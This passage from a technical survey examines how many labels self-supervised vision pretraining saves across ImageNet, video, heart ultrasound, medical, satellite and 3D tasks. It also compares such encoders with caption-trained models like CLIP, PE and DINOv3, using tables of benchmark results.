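People often have unlabelled images of the kind they want to classify. For example, a hospital with a million unlabelled scans can pretrain on them before a doctor labels a few hundred. Careful image selection also seems less important for large web collections. In Lowe and colleagues' comparison, a ViT-L/14 called Franca, pretrained on the web collection LAION, scored 83.4% with a linear probe, against 80.3% for a ViT-L/16 pretrained with iBOT on ImageNet. However, Franca's smaller patches helped it, and the test used all the ImageNet labels, so it doesn't show how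 many labels web pretraining saves.

Researchers also use labels to choose a method's settings. Hénaff and colleagues selected the changes in CPC v2 by the accuracy of a linear probe trained on the full labelled set. Assran and colleagues compared mask ratios and other settings using classifiers trained on 1% of the labels, but measuring accuracy also requires labelled test images. ImageNet's standard validation set has 50,000 labelled images, about four times as many as the 1% used for training.

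Counting those validation labels would make the saving much smaller. By a rough estimate, MSN needs 1,000 labels where a supervised network needs 93,000. If both also used 50,000 validation labels, the totals would be 51,000 and 143,000, and the saving would fall from a factor of about 90 to less than 3.

This way of counting is too harsh because choosing a setting extracts far less information from labels than training does. Picking the best of four mask ratios conveys at most two bits, while a single label from 1,000 classes can convey almost ten bits. A setting chosen once on ImageNet can also be reused in many later projects. The criticism is strongest when a method needs new settings for each dataset, since someone with 1,000 labels doesn't have another 50,000 for choosing them.

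Weak baselines can also make the saving look larger than it is. To guard against this, Hénaff and colleagues tried several supervised networks, tuned them for small budgets and used the same image alterations as in CPC v2's pretraining. But their supervised networks did not use the unlabelled images. One way to use them is pseudo-labelling, in which a classifier trained on the labelled images guesses the classes of the rest and then learns from its guesses. Related methods train the classifier to give consistent answers when an image changes slightly.

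With 1% of the labels, CPC v2 was much more accurate than these alternatives. Pseudo-labelling raised top-five accuracy from 44.1% to 51.6%, while CPC v2 reached 78.3%. With 10% of the labels, a consistency method called unsupervised data augmentation reached 88.5%, and CPC v2 needed about half as many labels to match it. CPC v2 therefore reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of about 2 compared with this method, and almost 4 compared with the purely supervised baseline.

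Hénaff and colleagues reply that such methods benefit from assuming that every unlabelled image belongs to one of the known classes. That assumption holds for ImageNet but not for most image collections. They also point out that most of the competing results came from smaller networks. Pretraining and pseudo-labelling can also work together. According to Assran and colleagues, the best published result with 1% of the labels in 2022 was 76.6%, from a version of SimCLRv2 that was pretrained, fine-tuned and then trained again on its own predictions.

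## Do the savings hold for video, medical images and other tasks?

ImageNet is well suited to saving labels because its unlabelled photographs are plentiful, balanced and of the same kind as the test images. Other tasks often lack one of these advantages, and their label savings range from roughly a hundredfold to none.

### Recognising actions with fewer labelled clips

Bardes and colleagues tested how well V-JEPA, which predicts the features of hidden video blocks, performs with few labels. They froze the encoder and trained an attentive probe on 5%, 10% or 50% of the labelled clips in Kinetics-400 and Something-Something-v2. Five percent is about 29 clips per class in Kinetics-400 and 48 in Something-Something-v2. They averaged the results for each share over three random selections of clips.

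They ran the same test on VideoMAE and VideoMAEv2, which predict pixels, and on MVD, which predicts the features of a frozen pretrained encoder. The "drop" columns show how many points of accuracy each model loses when the share of labels falls from 50% to 5%.

| Encoder | Kinetics-400, 5% | 10% | 50% | Drop | Something-Something-v2, 5% | 10% | 50% | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVD, ViT-L | 62.6 | 68.3 | 77.2 | 14.6 | 42.9 | 49.5 | 61.0 | 18.1 |
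| VideoMAE, ViT-H | 62.3 | 68.5 | 78.2 | 15.9 | 41.4 | 48.1 | 60.5 | 19.1 |
| VideoMAEv2, ViT-g | 37.0 | 48.8 | 67.8 | 30.8 | 28.0 | 37.3 | 54.0 | 26.0 |
| V-JEPA, ViT-H | 67.0 | 72.1 | 80.2 | 13.2 | 51.9 | 57.5 | 67.3 | 15.4 |
| V-JEPA, ViT-H, 384 pixels | 68.2 | 72.8 | 80.6 | 12.4 | 54.0 | 59.3 | 67.9 | 13.9 |

V-JEPA lost the least accuracy on both datasets. The standard deviation between selections of clips was at most one point, so lucky selections don't explain its lead. VideoMAEv2 did worst, although it is the largest network in the table.

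By interpolation, VideoMAE would need about 8.5% of the Kinetics-400 labels to match the accuracy that the standard V-JEPA reaches with 5%, a 1.7-fold saving in labels. On Something-Something-v2, VideoMAE would need about 16%, a 3.3-fold saving. When V-JEPA uses 10% of the labels, the savings are almost the same (1.8-fold and 3.4-fold), even though its lead in accuracy is smaller.

V-JEPA's extra pretraining on Something-Something-v2 clips probably explains part of the larger saving on that dataset. Every network in the test was pretrained, so these ratios only compare one pretrained encoder with another.

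### EchoJEPA and heart ultrasound

In medicine, labels usually have to come from specialists, while hospitals store many unlabelled scans. Munim, Fallahpour and colleagues (2026), in *EchoJEPA*, applied V-JEPA 2's objective to echocardiograms, which are ultrasound videos of the heart. Their model takes 24 frames per second instead of V-JEPA 2's four, because some heart movements last only 50 to 100 milliseconds. Training also uses larger crops, to avoid cutting out parts of the heart, and stretches the picture less, because stretching distorts the proportions that doctors measure.

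The largest model, EchoJEPA-G, has 1.1 billion parameters and learned from 18 million private videos of about 300,000 patients. To compare prediction targets, Munim and colleagues also trained two ViT-L encoders on 525,000 public videos for about the same number of steps. EchoJEPA-L predicts features, and EchoMAE-L predicts pixels, as VideoMAE does.

They froze every encoder and trained the same attentive probe on each to recognise 12 standard views of the heart. They also used two existing echocardiogram models as baselines. EchoPrime was trained on 12 million videos paired with medical reports, and PanEcho was trained with labels on more than a million videos. The figures are percentage accuracies, and those for 1% and 10% of the labels are averages of three runs.

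| Encoder | 1% of labels | 10% of labels | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoPrime | 21.6 | 32.1 | 42.1 |
| PanEcho | 21.5 | 30.6 | 41.9 |
| EchoMAE-L | 21.9 | 34.5 | 40.4 |
| EchoJEPA-L | 57.6 | 80.1 | 85.5 |
| EchoJEPA-G | 78.6 | 84.4 | 87.4 |

With 1% of the labels, EchoJEPA-L beat the pixel-trained encoder using all of them, a more than 100-fold saving in labels. That saving may be overstated. The three baselines were trained in different ways, yet all score only 40% to 42%, and the probe's design and tuning method came from V-JEPA 2, so they may suit the JEPA encoders better.

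Munim and colleagues also list a learning rate about 50 times lower for EchoMAE-L than for the other ViT-L encoder, although they describe the objective as the only difference between the two. Both encoders started from weights pretrained on ordinary video, so the lower rate may have left EchoMAE-L less adapted to ultrasound.

Feature prediction has a smaller advantage in estimating two measurements of the heart. One is the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat, with error given in percentage points. The other is the peak pressure in the right ventricle, in millimetres of mercury. The probes were trained on all the labels.

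| Encoder | Ejection fraction, adults | Ejection fraction, children, probe trained on adults | Ejection fraction, children, probe trained on children | Right ventricular pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoPrime | 5.33 | 5.10 | 4.53 | 5.65 |
| PanEcho | 5.43 | 5.66 | 5.34 | 5.49 |
| EchoMAE-L | 8.15 | 6.79 | 6.75 | 5.36 |
| EchoJEPA-L | 5.97 | 6.31 | 5.12 | 5.01 |
| EchoJEPA-G | 4.26 | 4.32 | 3.88 | 4.54 |

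EchoJEPA-L's error in estimating pressure is only 7% lower than EchoMAE-L's, and EchoMAE-L, which is trained on pixels, beats both outside baselines. EchoJEPA-L does worse than EchoPrime and PanEcho at estimating adults' ejection fraction, although it is twice as accurate at recognising views.

EchoJEPA-G also made thousands of labelled scans of children unnecessary for one task. With a probe trained only on adults, it had a lower error on children's scans than any of the three baselines had after training on such scans. EchoJEPA-L did not achieve this result, so it depends on the larger model and its private data.

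### Does speckle favour feature targets?

Ultrasound images contain speckle, a grainy pattern that arises when echoes from structures too small to resolve interfere with one another. Speckle contains little information about the shape of the heart. Munim and colleagues argue that a model trained to predict pixels has to reproduce speckle to lower its loss, while a slowly changing target encoder suppresses it and keeps stable features such as the chambers and the movement of their walls.

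The argument is plausible but too strong as stated. Suppose a hidden pixel has the value $a + n$, where $a$ comes from the anatomy and $n$ is speckle that averages zero and can't be inferred from the visible blocks. The expected squared error of a prediction $p$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a-p)^2\big] + \mathrm{Var}(n) .$$

The second term doesn't depend on $p$, so random speckle adds a constant to the loss and the best prediction is still the anatomy alone. The speckle does make the training signal noisier. If some of it persists from one frame or patch to the next, the network can partly predict it, so a pixel loss rewards learning it.

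Munim and colleagues also darkened the deeper parts of the picture or added shadows. This raised EchoJEPA-G's error in ejection fraction by 2.3% on average, compared with 3.7% for PanEcho and 16.8% for EchoPrime. But darkening a picture leaves its speckle pattern in place, so this test doesn't show whether speckle explains the difference between the targets. Filtering out the speckle before pretraining both ViT-L encoders would be a more direct test.

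### Eleven medical datasets, mixed results

*Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning in Medical Imaging* (Bundele, Sarıtaş and colleagues, 2024) tested eight methods on 11 datasets, including tissue slides, chest X-rays, retinal scans and CT images. All eight methods compare views of an image, as SimCLR and DINO do, so the results don't cover masked prediction. For each dataset, the team pretrained a small network on the unlabelled training images, shrunk to 64 pixels, and then trained a linear classifier on the frozen features.

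With a ResNet-50, random starting weights and all the labels, the best self-supervised method beat supervised training on seven of the 11 datasets. Four of those wins were by less than half a percentage point. On TissueMNIST, which contains microscope images of kidney cells, supervised training won by 70.0% to 59.7%. Supervised training had an advantage because it could adjust all the network's weights, but self-supervised learning also had one because its score was the best of eight on each dataset.

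When the labels were reduced from 100% to 1%, five of the methods lost between 5 and 9 points on average, depending on the method and network. The loss varied far more between individual datasets. On PathMNIST, a set of colon tissue slides, MoCo v3 scored about 92.6% with 1% of the labels, or 900 images. Training the same network from scratch on all 90,000 labelled images gave 91.5%, so here pretraining saved about 99% of the labels. On OrganSMNIST, a set of CT images of 11 organs, MoCo v3 lost almost 22 points when the labels fell to 1%.

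A small drop in accuracy can also mean that the model performed poorly even with all the labels. On BreastMNIST, a set of breast ultrasound images, a ViT-S pretrained with DINO reached 73.1% accuracy with 1% of the labels, the same as with all of them. But even with all the labels, it ranked healthy and diseased cases no better than chance. A classifier would reach the same accuracy by giving every image the more common label.

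Bundele and colleagues also tried starting the pretraining on medical images from weights trained with ImageNet labels. This helped most when medical labels were scarce. Even with all the medical labels, it raised the accuracy of DINO with a ResNet-50 on retinal scans from 60.7% to 80.6%. ImageNet weights learned without labels worked about as well.

However, starting from ImageNet weights also improves supervised training. When both approaches started from these weights, fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on all the medical labels beat the best self-supervised result on seven datasets, lost on three and tied on one. Extra pretraining on the medical images may therefore not help someone who has plenty of labels and a free ImageNet model.

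Fine-tuning can be less repeatable, though, which matters when a project has only one small labelled set. On RetinaMNIST, which has 1,080 training images, the fine-tuned network's accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.7 points, compared with 1.2 to 3.3 for classifiers on frozen features. On chest X-rays, however, half of the frozen encoders varied more than the fine-tuned network. The figures for frozen encoders may also be too low, because only the classifier's training was repeated, which leaves out differences between pretraining runs.

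### Satellite images don't always need satellite pretraining

Agrawal, Sathish and Nambiar (2026), in *Satellite Pretraining Is Not One Thing*, tested whether it helps to pretrain on the kind of image the task uses. They compared pairs of public encoders that share an objective and a network design. One encoder in each pair learned from ordinary images and the other from satellite images. They froze the encoders, trained classifiers on 10% of the images in each of five datasets, and averaged the results over six random splits.

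The table covers the four pairs trained without captions. It gives the satellite encoder's lead with a linear probe, in percentage points.

| Satellite encoder | Compared with | PatternNet | RSICD | EuroSAT | UC Merced | RESISC45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SatDINO | DINO | +0.3 | +1.9 | +0.1 | +0.8 | +1.7 |
| DINOv3-SAT | DINOv3 | −1.9 | −13.3 | −1.6 | −22.5 | −12.4 |
| SatMAE | MAE | −2.0 | −2.6 | −1.2 | −8.8 | −6.5 |
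| Scale-MAE | MAE | +0.1 | +4.7 | +0.8 | −2.2 | +1.9 |

SatMAE and Scale-MAE are masked autoencoders of the same size that learned from the same collection of satellite images, but one mostly did better than the ordinary MAE and the other did worse on every dataset. The most visible difference between them is that Scale-MAE's position embeddings account for how much ground each pixel covers. DINOv3-SAT learned from 493 million satellite images but did far worse than the ordinary DINOv3.

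The differences, in both directions, were largest when 1% to 5% of the labels were used and for small structures such as sports courts and storage tanks. Using an attentive probe led to the same overall conclusions, so the method of reading out the features doesn't explain the differences. But because these are public encoders, the pairs may differ in training details other than the images.

In *Is Self-Supervised Pre-training on Satellite Imagery Better than ImageNet?*, Lahrichi, Sheng and colleagues (2025) avoided some of that problem by pretraining the models themselves. They used MAE and SwAV, a method that compares views of an image, on ImageNet and on a new worldwide set of satellite images. On six tasks with few labels, the satellite images brought only modest gains over ImageNet, and they think these gains may not justify the cost of collecting the images and training on them.

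### A masked autoencoder that labels its own images

Pretraining may also disappoint when the unlabelled set is small. Faysal, Rostami and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Masked Autoencoders*, worked with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each have 50,000 small training pictures, in 10 and 100 classes. Their method, SSMAE, trains a ViT-B to reconstruct hidden patches and classify images at the same time. After a warm-up, it adds pseudo-labelling. The loss is

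$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}} + 0.75\,g\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pseudo}},$$

where the three terms cover reconstruction, true labels and guessed labels. The switch $g$ is 1 only while the model's confident predictions are at least 70% accurate on held-out labelled pictures. A guess counts only if the model is more than 95% confident and gives the same answer for a lightly and a heavily altered copy of the picture.

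| Method | CIFAR-10, 10% of labels | CIFAR-10, 40% | CIFAR-100, 10% | CIFAR-100, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT trained from scratch | 47.6 | 72.1 | 20.9 | 39.1 |
| MAE, then fine-tuning | 54.8 | 72.8 | 21.7 | 40.1 |
| SSMAE, then fine-tuning | 56.8 | 74.7 | 22.7 | 41.3 |

The gains are small when measured in labels saved. With 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels, MAE does about as well as a ViT without pretraining would with 13.6%, a 1.4-fold saving, and SSMAE raises this to 1.5-fold. On CIFAR-100, the savings are only 1.1-fold for MAE and 1.2-fold for SSMAE.

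Removing the reconstruction loss from SSMAE lowered accuracy from 66.4% to 64.2% on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels. Dropping the requirement that the two copies agree lowered it to 61.8%, so much of the benefit comes from careful labelling rather than masked prediction. All these accuracies are low for CIFAR. Faysal and colleagues report no repeated runs, so the one-point differences on CIFAR-100 could be due to chance. The switch also needs extra labelled pictures.

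A small unlabelled set doesn't always rule out a large gain, as VideoMAE's results on HMDB51 showed.

### Learning three-dimensional scenes from unlabelled views

The labels for three-dimensional reconstruction are camera positions and distances, which are expensive to measure. Ordinary video shows scenes from many positions but lacks these labels. *MaskedVGGT* (Zou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a network can learn from such video before it trains on labelled data.

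1. A frozen DINOv3 encoder turns each view of a scene into patch features.
2. The training program keeps about a fifth of the views complete and hides 95% of the patch features in the others.
3. A new transformer, which exchanges information between views, predicts what is hidden. Its targets come from a moving-average copy of itself that receives all the views complete. The program sorts the copy's features into clusters, and the transformer predicts the cluster of each hidden patch.
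4. Zou and colleagues then add output layers for camera position and depth, and fine-tune the whole model on labelled scenes.

They compared this with supervised training from the start, using the same design, labelled scenes and total number of updates. Part of that total went to pretraining for MaskedVGGT, so it had fewer supervised updates. The supervised models also used DINOv3, so the comparison isolates what the new transformer learned from unlabelled views. The camera scores summarise how often the estimated positions are within error limits of up to 30 degrees. Higher camera scores and lower depth scores are better.

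| Parameters | Labelled datasets | Total updates | Training | Camera, DL3DV | Camera, ETH3D | Camera, TUM-Dynamic | Depth error, Sintel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 122 million | 1 | 120,000 | supervised | 35.9 | 4.2 | 7.8 | 0.381 |
| 122 million | 1 | 120,000 | MaskedVGGT | 54.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 | 0.328 |
| 401 million | 10 | 180,000 | supervised | 36.3 | 4.6 | 5.7 | 0.395 |
| 401 million | 10 | 180,000 | MaskedVGGT | 66.5 | 16.8 | 23.2 | 0.314 |
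| 1.1 billion | 20 | 240,000 | supervised | 91.3 | 40.7 | 37.4 | 0.234 |
| 1.1 billion | 20 | 240,000 | MaskedVGGT | 92.6 | 49.3 | 58.8 | 0.204 |

Training used scenes from DL3DV but not from the other three datasets. In the largest models, which had the most labelled data, pretraining added only about one point on DL3DV but 21 on TUM-Dynamic, so testing on DL3DV alone would have missed most of the benefit.

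Adding unlabelled video of mostly static scenes improved the small model's camera score by 7.9 points on DL3DV and 7.8 on TUM-Dynamic. But those runs also had twice as many pretraining updates, and longer pretraining helped by itself, so the new videos may account for only part of the gain. Zou and colleagues also used the same labelled data for both methods, so their results show that pretraining makes better use of a fixed set of labels and updates, but not how many labels it could replace.

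Pretraining can also hurt performance here. Updating DINOv3 during pretraining instead of freezing it lowered the small model's camera score from 54.2 to 28.3, below the 35.9 from supervised training alone.

### What predicts a large saving?

Adding similar training data usually helps. When Bardes and colleagues added Something-Something-v2 clips to V-JEPA's Kinetics training set, accuracy on that dataset rose, but accuracy on Kinetics-400 fell from 75.8% to 72.9%. All the runs had the same number of steps, so adding the clips left fewer steps for Kinetics. Bundele and colleagues found that merging three sets of CT images improved accuracy, while merging CT images with chest X-rays and tissue slides did not.

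Pretraining on data closer to the task can also make up for having less of it. In *Mask What Matters*, Lang, Braun and Valada (2026) pretrained a V-JEPA variant only on driving videos, with masks that leave moving objects visible more often. With the encoder frozen, it scored 73.2 for segmenting street scenes, compared with 72.0 for a DINOv3 ViT-L trained on far more images. But DINOv2 was better at estimating depth. The satellite results also show that images of the right subject can't compensate for an unsuitable training method.

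Pretraining is more likely to give a large gain when labels are scarce, provided the features already separate the classes. They did so for colon tissue but not for CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, MAE's lead over training from scratch shrank from 7.3 points with 10% of the labels to 0.7 with 40%. The saving also depends on the baseline, so an encoder that saves many labels compared with random weights may save none compared with a free model pretrained on ImageNet.

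It is harder to tell in advance whether an objective keeps the detail a task needs. EchoJEPA's feature targets helped a lot with recognising views but only slightly with estimating pressure. Pixels are not always the better target for geometry either, despite Pixio's strong depth results. In a separate set of MaskedVGGT runs, predicting clusters of features gave a camera score of 77.3, against 58.1 for predicting pixels. However, MaskedVGGT's transformer receives DINOv3 features instead of an image, so it may lack the fine detail needed to rebuild the pixels. Agrawal and colleagues recommend testing each candidate encoder on labelled images from the task, because an encoder's training data alone is not a reliable guide.

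## How do these encoders compare with ones trained on captions, and does scale change the answer?

With the encoders discussed so far, a classifier needs fewer labelled pictures, but still at least one of each class. An encoder trained on captioned pictures can sort pictures without any labelled examples, using only the names of the classes.

### Classifying pictures by name

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has an image encoder and a text encoder. It learned from 400 million pictures with captions from the web. For a batch of $N$ pairs, the encoders turn picture $i$ into a vector $u_i$ and its caption into a vector $v_i$, both of length 1, and training minimises

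$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i}\left[\log\frac{\exp(u_i^\top v_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_i^\top v_j/\tau)} + \log\frac{\exp(u_i^\top v_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j^\top v_i/\tau)}\right] .$$

The first term is small when each picture is closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch, and the second is small when each caption is closer to its own picture than to the other pictures. The loss is essentially SimCLR's, with a caption in place of the second view of the picture.

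To classify a picture, the program uses the text encoder to convert a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a beagle", into a vector. It then picks the class whose vector is closest to the picture's. This method, called zero-shot classification, works on a new list of classes without further training.

Siméoni and colleagues list a CLIP ViT-L at 76.6% on ImageNet with no labelled images, while Masked Siamese Networks (MSN) needed about 13 per class to reach 75.7%. CLIP trained on about 300 times as many pictures, all with captions, so the comparison is weak evidence of which training method is better. But someone who only wants to classify common objects may not need to label any training images.

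Yang and colleagues, who developed Pixio, argue that models trained on captions, or multimodal language models, are now better suited to classification than self-supervised encoders. Classification is Pixio's weak point, but their argument is reasonable for objects that people often name online. It is weaker for a factory's own defect categories, which web captions are unlikely to mention.

### Labels, captions or neither

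Class labels cost the most to obtain. Web captions cost much less because people have already written them for other purposes. Many pictures have no caption, though, while self-supervised training can use any picture. Yang and colleagues also note that captions can be incomplete or irrelevant and rarely describe subtle lighting or complicated spatial arrangements.

Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026), in *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, worked out how many labelled images a class name is worth. They assume that the features of a class's images scatter around an unknown centre with variance $\sigma_{\text{img}}^2$, and that the vector for its name misses this centre with variance $\sigma_{\text{name}}^2$. Given $n$ labelled images with average $\bar{x}$ and a name vector $t$, the best estimate of the centre is

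$$\hat{m} = \frac{n\,\bar{x} + \kappa\,t}{n+\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\sigma_{\text{img}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{name}}^2} .$$

The name therefore counts as $\kappa$ extra images. If the images have a variance of 4 and the name's error has a variance of 1, then $\kappa = 4$. The name has half the weight when there are four labelled images and a fifth when there are 16.

Bensaid and colleagues measured a value of four to eight labelled images per class for encoders trained contrastively on captions, or 4,000 to 8,000 labels across ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

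They also tested frozen ViT-B encoders on 11 classification datasets. The table shows average accuracies in per cent. Every row except DINOv3's uses class names as additional training examples. PE is Perception Encoder, a newer caption-trained model from Meta.

| Encoder | Names only | 1 image per class | 16 images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 65.3 | 71.1 | 81.4 |
| PE | 79.7 | 82.7 | 88.0 |
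| DINOv3 | not possible | 62.0 | 86.2 |
| CLIP and DINOv3 together | not reported | 74.8 | 87.2 |
| PE and DINOv3 together | not reported | 83.2 | 89.2 |

With one labeled image per class, DINOv3 does worse than CLIP does with only the class names. With eight, DINOv3 reaches 83.1%, which is better than PE does with only the class names. Captions are therefore most useful when labels are very scarce. By 16 images per class, DINOv3 has overtaken CLIP, and most of the combined model's lead over CLIP comes from DINOv3's features.

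### The same pictures with and without captions

CLIP and DINO differ in training data as well as in method. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of data and method in *Data or Language Supervision* by training both models on the same 10 million web images for 20 epochs, each with a ViT-B/16. Only CLIP received the captions. The researchers then fitted linear probes.

| Encoder | ImageNet-1K | Car models | Bird species | Flowers |
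|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, original | 79.5 | 80.8 | 74.9 | 89.7 |
| DINO, original | 76.1 | 61.2 | 71.0 | 83.2 |
| CLIP, same pictures | 65.8 | 74.7 | 52.3 | 78.7 |
| DINO, same pictures | 66.4 | 54.1 | 43.0 | 80.7 |

CLIP's lead on ImageNet disappeared, so that lead probably came from its larger training set. CLIP still led by more than 20 points on car models. Captions often name a car's make and model, which trains CLIP to separate cars that look alike, while DINO gets no such signal. Liu and colleagues conclude that captions help with fine distinctions in general, but DINO did better than CLIP on flowers.

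They also connected each encoder to a language model and tested the combined model on questions about pictures. Scores were similar on most tasks, but on questions that involved reading text in the picture, CLIP averaged 47.5% and DINO 40.0%.

The test was small, and both methods used the same learning rate and number of epochs, which may not have suited them equally well.

### Web-SSL at two billion pictures

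In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on a much larger scale, using 2 billion images from MetaCLIP, a public collection built to reproduce CLIP's training data. Their Web-SSL models include Web-DINO, which they trained with DINOv2's method on the images alone. They also trained CLIP models of the same sizes on the same images with their captions.

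Fan and colleagues froze each encoder, connected it to the language model Llama-3 8B and trained the combination to answer questions about pictures. The next table shows scores after each encoder had processed 2 billion pictures. The overall score covers 16 benchmarks, and the text score averages the four that involve charts, documents or other writing.

| Encoder parameters | Web-DINO, overall | CLIP, overall | Web-DINO, text | CLIP, text |
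|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 49.0 | 52.3 | 23.3 | 36.5 |
| 2 billion | 50.8 | 53.0 | 26.8 | 36.1 |
| 3 billion | 51.7 | 53.2 | 28.3 | 36.8 |
| 5 billion | 52.8 | 52.5 | 30.2 | 34.9 |
| 7 billion | 53.9 | 53.0 | 31.4 | 35.3 |

Web-DINO improves steadily with size while CLIP hardly changes, and Web-DINO overtakes CLIP between 3 and 5 billion parameters. The largest Web-DINO still trails CLIP on text but leads by about six points on questions that depend mainly on objects and space.

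Fan and colleagues infer that self-supervised training scales better than training on captions. Their results support this for the recipes they tested, but they kept each method's settings the same at every model size, so CLIP's plateau may partly reflect poor tuning. Web-DINO also processes several crops of each picture, so training it and CLIP on the same number of pictures doesn't equalize computation.

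Larger Web-DINO models scored higher only when trained on varied data. With ImageNet-1K as the training set, the overall score stayed near 46 as the model grew from 1 to 5 billion parameters.

Training the 7-billion-parameter model for longer on the 2 billion images improved some of its abilities and weakened others. The results in the last three columns come from linear probes.

| Pictures processed | Questions, overall | Questions, text | ImageNet-1K | ADE20K mIoU | NYUv2 error |
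|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 53.9 | 31.4 | 86.0 | 49.1 | 0.380 |
| 4 billion | 54.4 | 35.6 | 86.3 | 47.4 | 0.416 |
| 8 billion | 55.2 | 39.4 | 86.5 | 42.1 | 0.491 |

Web-DINO got worse at segmentation and depth estimation as its ImageNet accuracy rose, the same loss of local detail that DINOv3's Gram anchoring was designed to repair. Even so, it stayed ahead of the largest released MetaCLIP model on both tasks. The smallest Web-DINO scored 46.6 on ADE20K segmentation with a depth error of 0.364, compared with 38.0 and 0.524 for that MetaCLIP model. Both learned from MetaCLIP images, so the gap probably comes from the training objective, not the data.

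### Learning to read without captions

Web pictures contain signs, labels and diagrams, so an encoder can learn the shapes of letters without captions. Fan and colleagues tested this by changing the share of such pictures in the training set. In each run, they showed a 2-billion-parameter Web-DINO 2 billion pictures in total, repeating pictures when the set was smaller.

| Encoder | Training pictures | Overall | Text |
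|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | all | 53.0 | 36.1 |
| Web-DINO | all | 50.8 | 26.8 |
| Web-DINO | those with readable text (50.3%) | 53.4 | 33.2 |
| Web-DINO | charts, tables and documents (1.3%) | 53.7 | 40.4 |

The smallest set has about 26 million images, so training repeated each one roughly 77 times. Training on this set raised the text score by 13.6 points, enough to overtake CLIP, and lowered the score on general questions by only 2.1 points.

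So selecting the right pictures can make up for a lack of captions. But Fan and colleagues did not train CLIP on the selected pictures, and doing so might have improved CLIP too.

Masked pixel prediction also benefits from training on web images. A masked autoencoder with 5 billion parameters, trained on the full collection, averaged 32.7 on the text benchmarks, compared with 30.2 for Web-DINO at the same size, but it scored lower overall (51.5 against 52.8). Reconstructing pixels may help a model read text because the exact shapes of letters matter.

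Human language still influenced which pictures these encoders were trained on. MetaCLIP selects pictures by matching their captions to a list of concepts, and Fan and colleagues used a vision-language model to find pictures that contained text.

### DINOv3 against caption-trained encoders

DINOv3 has 6.7 billion parameters. Its main training phase ran for 1 million steps of 4,096 images each, or about 4 billion images counting repeats. The largest PE model was trained on 86 billion images, also counting repeats, each paired with a caption.

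Siméoni and colleagues used linear probes to compare frozen encoders. SigLIP 2 is Google's successor to SigLIP, which replaced CLIP's loss with a separate yes-or-no decision for each picture-caption pair. ObjectNet contains deliberately difficult photographs of everyday objects, and iNaturalist 2021 tests recognition of plant and animal species.

| Encoder | Captions | ImageNet-1K | ObjectNet | iNaturalist 2021 | ADE20K mIoU | NYUv2 error |
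|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE, ViT-G | yes | 89.3 | 80.2 | 87.0 | 38.9 | 0.590 |
| SigLIP 2, ViT-g | yes | 89.1 | 78.6 | 82.7 | 42.7 | 0.494 |
| DINOv2, ViT-g | no | 87.3 | 66.4 | 86.1 | 49.5 | 0.372 |
| Web-DINO, 7 billion | no | 85.9 | 69.7 | 74.1 | 42.7 | 0.466 |
| DINOv3, 7 billion | no | 88.4 | 79.0 | 89.8 | 55.9 | 0.309 |

DINOv3 trails PE by 0.9 points on ImageNet, but the two tie at 90.4% when the labels are corrected. A 22-billion-parameter ViT trained on billions of labelled images scored 89.5% under a slightly different test. At this scale, the three kinds of supervision give almost the same ImageNet accuracy.

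On dense tasks, DINOv3 beats both caption-trained encoders by at least 13 points in segmentation, and its depth error is more than a third lower. It is also much better at finding other photographs of the same building, scoring 60.7 on a difficult set of Oxford landmarks, compared with 32.7 for PE.

DINOv3 leads in segmentation even among networks of the same size, so size doesn't explain the gap. On ADE20K, the ViT-L version of DINOv3 scored 54.9, compared with 43.6 for SigLIP 2 and 39.7 for PE, although that version was distilled from the 7-billion-parameter DINOv3. The use of captions is a more likely reason. A caption such as "a dog on a beach" describes the whole picture without identifying which patches contain the dog, and CLIP's loss compares only one vector per picture.

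These tests may understate how much local detail PE contains, because they use each encoder's last layer, and PE's developers report that its best features are in earlier layers. The developers also made a separate version for dense tasks by training it to match a segmentation model. That version scored 49.3 on ADE20K, still well below DINOv3.

A smaller comparison had a similar result. *Technical Report for the ICRA 2026 GOOSE 2D Fine-Grained Semantic Segmentation Challenge* (2026) compared ViT-L encoders on outdoor scenes. Masked and self-supervised models did best, followed by caption-trained ones. The report attributes the whole 4.7-point spread to pretraining, but pretraining includes the data as well as the objective.

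DINOv3 is weaker than PE when a picture has to be identified by the text in it. On Logo-2K+, a set of company logos, DINOv3 scored 86.0%, up from DINOv2's 52.9% but below PE's 93.2%. On one set of product photographs, it trailed PE by more than 15 points. Siméoni and colleagues attribute this to training without captions, but the Web-SSL experiments suggest that training on more pictures that contain text would help.

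DINOv3 recognised 95.0% of car models and PE 96.5%, a much smaller disadvantage than DINO had in Liu and colleagues' test. With more data and a larger network, an encoder may therefore learn many distinctions without captions that a small one learns only from captions.

### Choosing pictures with the tests in mind

Web-DINO and DINOv3 are about the same size and use related methods, yet DINOv3 does much better on every test in the table. Gram anchoring explains some of its lead on dense tasks, but not its 15.7-point lead on iNaturalist. The selection of training images is one likely reason.

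Siméoni and colleagues combined three sources of pictures. For the largest, they grouped their 17 billion Instagram pictures by similarity and sampled evenly from the groups, which left 1.7 billion. They also retrieved pictures that resembled those in chosen datasets and added public datasets directly, including ImageNet and a collection of street scenes.

They tested these choices in shorter training runs.

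| Training pictures | ImageNet-1K, linear probe | ObjectNet | iNaturalist 2021 | Paris landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unselected | 84.8 | 70.3 | 70.1 | 63.3 |
| Balanced groups | 85.4 | 72.3 | 81.3 | 85.2 |
| Retrieved by similarity | 86.7 | 70.7 | 86.0 | 82.7 |
| Final mixture | 87.2 | 72.8 | 87.0 | 85.9 |

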